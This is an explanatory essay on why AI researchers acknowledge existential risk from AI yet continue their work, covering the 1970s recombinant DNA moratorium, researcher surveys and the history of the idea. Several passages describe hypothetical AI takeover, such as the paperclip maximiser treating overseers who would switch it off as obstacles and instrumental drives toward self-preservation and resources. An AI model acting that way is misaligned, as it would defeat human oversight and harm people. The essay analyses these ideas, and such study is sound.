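# Why AI researchers acknowledge existential risk and why it often does not constrain their work

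## What it means to acknowledge a risk and to be constrained by it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers say that their field could cause human extinction, and most of them continue their research. "The Doomsday Invention", Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, records an example. Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was talking at the Royal Society in London with Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, on which current AI rests). Hinton expected AI, evidently meaning human-level AI, "no sooner than 2070", and he counted himself among the hopeless. Bostrom asked whether he meant that it would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorize people, and that agencies like the US National Security Agency were already trying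 to abuse similar technology. Asked why he then did the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The blog post *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) reproduces the exchange.

In 2015 Hinton was predicting that governments would use AI for political terror, which people can survive and sometimes overthrow, not that AI might kill everyone. He later changed his mind and left Google to warn about the technology, as The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* recounts. Researchers also give motives other than curiosity. The exchange is still a useful place to start, because Hinton named a serious harm, estimated when the technology would arrive and gave his reason for continuing, and expecting that harm had no visible effect on what he worked on.

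### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify, so what Hinton fears could become an existential risk, though he said nothing about permanence. Bostrom deliberately set a very high threshold. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes his remark that even the worst past catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and objects that such a threshold is callous and too high to be a useful measure. Because the threshold is so high, a researcher can worry a great deal about AI, surveillance and unemployment without acknowledging an existential risk.

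Strong AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In philosophy, the term can also mean a machine that really has a mind, which is a separate claim. Most arguments about extinction would apply even to a highly capable AI without a mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the current name for AI with this breadth of ability, whether or not it has a mind, although surveys define it in different ways. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

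Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of thought about AI and extinction, defines it more broadly as behaving in line with what somebody values, whether that is one individual, an organisation or all of humanity. On either definition, a system could be perfectly aligned with a secret police force, so Hinton's worry in 2015 was not about alignment.

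A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Their timeline is their estimate of when strong AI will arrive, often stated as the year by which they think it is 50% likely to have arrived. Hinton gave 2070 as the earliest date, so his 50% year, if he had one in mind, was 2070 or later.

A capable system with the wrong goal could be dangerous even if nobody built it to do harm. Burden retells Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. The system would treat the Earth and its inhabitants as raw material, and human overseers as an obstacle, since they would try to switch it off and fewer paperclips would result. Nobody gave it a goal of surviving or acquiring resources, but both help with almost any goal, so a good enough planner would tend to pursue both. Bostrom calls this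 instrumental convergence. He also argues that more intelligence would not by itself improve the goal, because skill at planning is compatible with any aim. Rewording the task to make it safe is harder than it looks. A system told to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely could never be quite certain of its count, so it would have a reason to keep recounting with all the machinery it could get. The argument assumes that an advanced system would choose its actions to maximise some expected score, which Burden questions. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously behave that way. The thought experiment therefore shows how things could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

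### Degrees of acknowledgement and of constraint

A researcher who acknowledges the risk may be doing any of four things. The weakest is calling the risk possible, which conveys little because few scientists will say that something of this kind is impossible. Giving a probability is more informative, because 1% and 30% would justify quite different conduct, but an answer on an anonymous survey commits nobody to anything. Signing a public statement attaches the researcher's name to the claim in front of employers and colleagues, but the claim is less precise, because people who sign the same wording may have very different probabilities in mind. Finally, a researcher may rank extinction as their chief worry about AI, ahead of misuse, job losses and other harms.

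These ways of acknowledging the risk do not form a sequence. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could still worry more about political terror because it seems nearer or more certain. Someone else could sign a statement about the risk but decline to give a number. Evidence that researchers acknowledge the risk in one way is therefore only weak evidence that they acknowledge it in another.

Constraint is a change in what someone researches, publishes, trains or releases, made because of the risk. It too comes in degrees:

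- adding safety work to what one was doing anyway
- changing topic
- withholding or delaying results
- stopping

Adding safety work is the weakest constraint. A laboratory can hire a safety team without changing anything else, and the team's success may make the rest of the work easier to defend. Changing topic removes one person's labour from the dangerous research, though a colleague may soon take it over. Withholding results slows that colleague down as well. Stopping is the strongest constraint, at least when a whole field does it, because nobody is left to continue the work.

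Under this definition, concern about the risk must cause the change in the work. A project that ends because the money ran out does not count as constrained, and neither does a release delayed because the product was not ready. It is often hard for outsiders to tell why an AI company changed its plans, but a case from biology in the 1970s has an unusually full record.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

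Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other colleagues and decided that autumn to postpone putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. The postponement became indefinite the following spring, after a co-worker left to start his own laboratory, so even here the risk explains why Berg delayed the step better than it explains how long the delay lasted.

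In a small example from the same history, Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to share his hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed for Lewis the ways he could force him to hand them over. Lewis supplied the samples a month later. NIH eventually adopted his idea of a signed agreement, but Fredrickson adds that a number of the researchers who signed did not keep to it.

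One laboratory's restraint did not hold the field back. By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) carrying resistance to different antibiotics, and had put the result into *E. coli*. Participants at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first was constructing new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues did not ask scientists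 to stop inserting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, only not to do it lightly.

The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, whose own work the request would restrict. Nobody had fallen ill, and the signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or perhaps never happen. Compliance seems to have been very good. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the moratorium, while Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, says so only as far as it is possible to know. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments already under way and argued for tighter restrictions.

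The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and on the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and let work proceed with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter. Watson had already called for an end to the moratorium without the proposed restrictions, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

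A scale of precautions replaced the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each level to a level of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench up to air locks and showers on exit. For the riskier work, it also called for weakened bacteria and viruses that could barely grow outside a laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose product might be harmful.

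NIH's advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference closed, and full guidelines followed in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could enforce the rules by withholding money. It did not substantially loosen them until the end of 1978. Biologists stopped for seven months and then worked under restrictions for nearly four years. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then without a documented hazard to public health, and concedes that the colleagues who saw no risk were right. The pause was not foolish given what anyone could have known in 1974, but people who pause over an undemonstrated hazard should expect to look overcautious sometimes.

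Critics suspect a less flattering motive. Sundaram asks whether the scientists were visibly proactive merely to forestall harsher regulation from outside. Some evidence supports this. On the third day of the conference, the group Science for the People circulated an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. That evening, a panel of lawyers described lawsuits and the authority the secretary of labor might have over the scientists' laboratories. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". Berg says that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others.

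The charge that the scientists acted to keep the government out fits the settlement of 1975 much better than the earlier deferrals. Berg postponed his experiment in 1971 under pressure from a worried colleague who telephoned him, when the controversy was still private among biologists. The signatories of 1974 asked a government agency to set up a committee and write guidelines, which they were unlikely to do if they wanted to keep the government out. Fear of the hazard seems to have started the pause, and fear of regulators seems to have had a good deal to do with how it ended. If so, the deferrals of 1971 and 1974 count as constraint in the full sense, while the settlement of 1975 was partly constraint by the risk and partly an effort to avoid regulation.

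Sundaram quotes a separate complaint from the historian Charles Weiner that the biologists had defined the matter as a technical problem with a technical fix and had excluded the purposes of the research, its long-term goals and its possible abuses. Biological warfare and gene therapy did not come up. Berg answers that these possibilities "were still far in the future", and that the participants accepted they would deal with them once they became imminent. Even in the best-known case of scientists restraining themselves, one reason they set some dangers aside was that those dangers seemed distant.

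The episode sets a high standard for AI because the biologists stopped without proof of harm, which is more than most fields have ever done. But stopping was easier for them because they were few, the pause was short, and one agency paid for most of the work. In 2004 Berg doubted that the model would succeed again in disputes where economic self-interest was heavily involved. AI researchers nevertheless met at the same conference centre in 2017, at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The biologists' meeting had produced a list of experiments not to do, but Sundaram reports that this one produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues.

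## How many AI researchers acknowledge existential risk

The researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 came by invitation, so their principles are weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. Surveys are better evidence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series, with four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In the latest results, published in September 2026, the median researcher gives a 10% probability to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Yet when a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk.

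### The AI Impacts surveys

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts asked them how likely each of five long-run outcomes for humanity would be if high-level machine intelligence were developed, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, such as human extinction. The medians add up to 80% rather than 100% because each was calculated separately.

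AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely it was that the best-known argument for worrying, the "intelligence explosion" argument, is broadly correct. According to this argument, machines that can do AI research would improve AI so fast that they would soon far surpass human ability. Half of the respondents thought the argument more likely wrong than right, and only 29% thought it more likely right, so belief in it does not fully explain the 5% figure. Many respondents presumably had some other route to catastrophe in mind, or weren't confident enough to answer zero.

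In 2022 AI Impacts again surveyed authors at the same two conferences and got 738 responses. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was again at least 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports the same for every year and every version of the question up to 2023.

The 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of the main risk question asked how likely future progress in AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, reports that 1,321 researchers answered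 this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

AI Impacts randomly assigned the other respondents to one of two similar questions with extra conditions, such as a limit of one hundred years. The median answer to one of these narrower questions was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader event that contains it. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the discrepancy suggests that these medians are accurate to within a factor of two at best. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%.

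According to AI Impacts' summary of its 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Similarly, Bao and colleagues found that 41% of the 2,352 AI scientists they surveyed saw both high risks and high benefits in the technology.

The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, went out in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was 10%, up from 5%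 the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled. People seem to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or above. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

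Respondents mostly agreed on safety research but were divided over the pace of AI development. In the fourth survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, in line with the broad agreement in 2023 that it deserved higher priority. AI Impacts also asked respondents which worldwide pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share of all respondents choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

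Extinction or disempowerment was given a probability of at least 10% by 51% of respondents, while 34% preferred a slower pace. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was also in the 51%, at least 17% of researchers gave the outcome a probability of 10% or more and did not want AI to slow down, provided the two questions had the same or similar respondents. The real figure is probably higher, because some of those who wanted a slower pace must have had other reasons. Most researchers support safety work, the weakest constraint on a scale that runs up to stopping, but only about a third support anything that would hold the field back.

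The answers to the fourth survey were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate all the AI models of 2026. The people whose conduct matters most are those at the frontier laboratories, and the survey team suspects that its sample contains too few of them because these companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a newer poll, an online survey of 103 AI researchers that the trade outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Even so, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be fairly good or very good, and 9.7% expected it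 to be extremely bad. The poll shows the same mix of hope and serious worry as earlier polling, but it is weak evidence because, with 103 respondents, chance alone could shift the larger of these figures by nearly ten points in either direction.

### What worries researchers most

The UCL team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suspected that a few powerful voices had distorted the public picture of what AI researchers think. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and produced 4,260 usable responses. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

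Respondents answered one question in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and effects on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk came to 3.4%, which would be roughly 126 people, below hype about AI at 5.1%.

That 3.4% is a narrow count. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), and some people in each may have had extinction in mind. One answer in the safety category was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Adding these four categories to the 3.4% gives 12%, but the true share must be lower, since some answers fell into more than one category and many worries about control are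 not about extinction. Even on this generous count, at least seven in eight researchers were thinking mainly of something else.

However, no single worry dominated. Respondents could name only one concern out of dozens, so nearly every concern got a small percentage. Only 4.5% of AI researchers named bias and 1.3% named environmental harm, which does not mean that the rest think those problems are negligible.

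The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible because UCL asked for a ranking and reported only the top of it, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher can honestly answer "misinformation" to UCL and "10%" to AI Impacts.

The AI Impacts respondents who supplied the 10% median ranked their concerns in much the same order. In its fourth survey, AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-three percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so of authoritarian control, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

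The two answers are consistent but still strange together. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked risks that way would put extinction far ahead of misinformation. Evidently most researchers don't. Some may care more about harms that are near, or that they feel able to do something about. Others may give the 10% figure when asked but seldom think about it otherwise. Neither survey distinguishes between these explanations. In either case, the probability seems unlikely to have much influence on researchers' choice of work if it has so little on their worries.

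When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers directly about the balance of risks and benefits, 87% said the benefits outweighed or matched the risks, and 9% said the risks were greater. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI was inevitable, and about 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### What lies behind the disagreement

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined why researchers' estimates range from 1% or less to 25% and beyond by asking a small group about their beliefs in more detail. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. About 10% responded, giving him 111 participants. Two-thirds were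 academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants first rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field drew from objections AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates. After reading a short text, they rated the statements again. The table gives the ratings from before the reading, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

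| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
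| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

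Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think the risks were overstated and the off switch was reliable, and to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected AIs to develop drives of their own also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These correlations don't establish that the field has two camps. A single scale from relaxed to worried, with most people in the middle, would produce the same correlations, and the averages for academics and industry researchers are mostly close to the middle. The figures for safety researchers are based on about ten people at most.

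Many participants did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence (the tendency that the paperclip example illustrates) or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. By contrast, everyone knew what a machine-learning algorithm was. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

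People who knew these concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who were not. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers learn the terms as part of their job.

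The reading exercise tested Field's suggestion more directly and did not support it. Field randomly assigned participants one of four texts: an essay by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, on why alignment is hard; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*; an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-term scenario; or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated Russell's essay the most plausible, but opinions shifted only slightly, and not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

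Among Field's participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of participants (about 21 people) and at most 42% agreed with both statements.

These people could hold both views consistently, because the statement about concern does not mention AGI. A researcher could worry about criminals using present-day AI to make a weapon while regarding AGI as a problem for later generations. But the overlap does show that agreeing one's profession should be concerned can commit a researcher to little, since it is compatible with thinking that the most discussed source of catastrophe needs no attention yet.

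### Criticism of the surveys

The most damaging objection to surveys about AI risk, if true, is that worried people are more likely to answer them. Suppose 10% of those invited respond, and half of the respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Based on the replies alone, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, depending on what the non-respondents think.

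Grace replies in the FAQ that AI Impacts worked hard to prevent such a bias. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants about $50 each so that uninterested people would have a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, which would be unlikely if questions about extinction had put sceptics off. Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but at most 10.3% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest.

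Grace's best evidence against self-selection comes from respondents who had given those effects little or very little thought. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so an influx of activists cannot explain the result. The Harvard study illustrates strong self-selection. People who chose to attend an event on AI risk, and who answered a slightly altered version of the same question, had a median between 40% and 60% before the event began. But if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be less a considered judgement than a natural number to write down for something bad that they can't rule out.

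Selection bias could also lead surveys to understate concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace found that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and gave higher probabilities of extinction when they did, so correcting for their lower response rate would slightly increase the overall level of concern.

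UCL's survey is at least as exposed to the problem. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6% among the people it e-mailed, but AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%. The UCL team counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, while AI Impacts counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. The stricter method lowers the rate for AI Impacts' fourth survey from 10% to 8%. UCL offered no payment, and its team accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

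Critics also object to the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for them to describe their concerns in other ways. This criticism applies more to the headlines than to the surveys. AI Impacts did ask about other concerns, and in 2023 half of its respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before any question had mentioned extinction. The full set of answers, unlike the median alone, also shows the uncertainty.

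Small changes of wording can have large effects, however. In 2023, two ways of asking when machines could do all human work produced median dates about seven decades apart. Grace says AI Impacts keeps using several wordings to expose such effects. On the risk questions, the medians ranged only from 5% to 10%. Journalists often shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction", which overstates what respondents said. The full phrase is close to the usual definition of an existential risk, so it is suitable for estimating how many researchers acknowledge one.

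The UCL team also notes that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts surveys. Some critics go further and suspect that the surveys exist to please funders who want alarming results. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes on paying respondents to reduce bias. Readers have to take her word that funding was easy to find. More reassuringly, AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016, which makes it hard to tune them to produce a rising number. O'Donovan and colleagues have a preference too. They present their 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks, and they conclude that policymakers should attend to present harms instead. Each team chose the kind of question most likely to bring out the worry it considers important.

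Some people doubt that respondents mean the numbers they give. Respondents with little practice in using probabilities might write 5% for something they consider a one-in-a-million chance. This could well be true of some of the low answers, but it is much less plausible for the 26% of respondents in the fourth survey who gave 25% or more, because people don't write 25% to mean "practically never".

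The remaining complaint is that AI researchers are not good at predicting the future of AI, and Grace largely accepts it. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and would treat them as rough estimates. But she argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, and that those of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be making the decision. She also argues that the surveys are useful even if the forecasts turn out to be poor. People had often assumed or said that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, and the answers of thousands of researchers have made that claim untenable.

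## Why AI researchers discuss existential risk openly

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the probability of human extinction in anonymous surveys. A smaller number say publicly, under their own names, that their field could end humanity. These public statements need more explanation, because people seldom volunteer such things about their own profession. The field's aim explains why the question comes up, and changes between 2009 and 2023 explain why researchers became willing to raise it in front of colleagues. Some researchers also feel a duty to warn, while critics suspect that others profit from warnings.

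### The aim of the field

AI had its official start in 1956, at a summer programme at Dartmouth College. The organisers' proposal, reproduced in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), was to find out how to make machines use language, solve problems that only humans could then solve, "and improve themselves". Anyone who takes this aim seriously has to wonder what would happen if it were achieved.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, said in a BBC broadcast in May 1951 that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years, if it came at all. In another talk from about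 the same time, he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant this, since he was also teasing intellectuals who feared for their jobs. Both talks were about the loss of human status and control, and he did not predict extinction in either.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described how people might lose control of machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He reported that checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, which he took as proof that a machine can produce something its maker did not put in. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but a fast machine could finish its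 task long before they do. In Wiener's mildest example, the owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. In his worst, a machine that has learned nuclear strategy from war games wins on points and destroys the country it was defending. If people cannot step in, he argued, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener also doubted that a machine, any more than a Roman slave, could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

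I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, supplied the intelligence explosion argument that AI Impacts later put to researchers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. People who built one would never need to invent anything again, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often leave out. Good evidently did not expect people to know how to control the machine beforehand. But its advice would be worth having only if it were already docile, so his condition assumes much of the control that the advice is supposed to provide.

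Good still wanted people to build the machine quickly, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but conceded that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's former assistant after Good had died.

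Russell thought that someone should ask the leaders of AI, "What if you succeed?" The question resembles one in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, where a young academic dismays a panel of famous literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The leaders of AI had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines but had hardly considered what would happen if they got them. Russell and Peter Norvig ended their 1995 textbook with a section on the question, though they reached no firm conclusion. According to Time, 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries use the book, so a great many AI students have encountered the question.

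But the field's aim cannot be the whole explanation, because it was much the same in 1956 as in 2023, and for most of that time few people in the field discussed the danger. Russell recalls that even in 2010 the people who worried about superhuman AI were mostly outsiders.

### How the subject became respectable

In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, a book about the ways humanity might not survive. Burden notes that even Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writers on runaway machine intelligence, at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". If an author who took extinction seriously thought this, an AI researcher with a reputation to protect had good reason to avoid the subject.

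The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the subject in 2008 to answer outsiders. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, appointed a panel on long-term AI futures. The Deccan Herald quoted him as saying that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", given how many people were voicing concern about intelligent machines. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the well-known researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell.

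Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe a panel that was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panellists who studied these fears suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The panel met at Asilomar partly in homage to the biologists who met there in 1975, but the chairs noted that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI scientists openly called progress in their own field somewhat disappointing.

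So the panel made the subject legitimate for eminent researchers while advising the public not to worry about it. Horvitz kept the subject going through a long-term project, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces back to the panel. By the time his co-chair Bart Selman gave a talk about five years after the panel met, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. In the slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the earlier warnings had come from outside the field and had struck researchers as alarmist. He attributes the change mainly to the fact that machine perception had finally started to work.

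Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Burden reports that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and thinks the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The book's effect is hard to separate from that of deep learning, which was advancing rapidly in the same years. The book can't have prompted Russell to speak publicly about the risk, because he began before it came out. He had become convinced by 2013, and that November he first tried out his ideas in public, on an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at an art gallery in south London. In April 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published a review of the film *Transcendence* in the Huffington Post. Russell dates his public commitment to the view that his own field posed "a potential risk to my own species" to this review.

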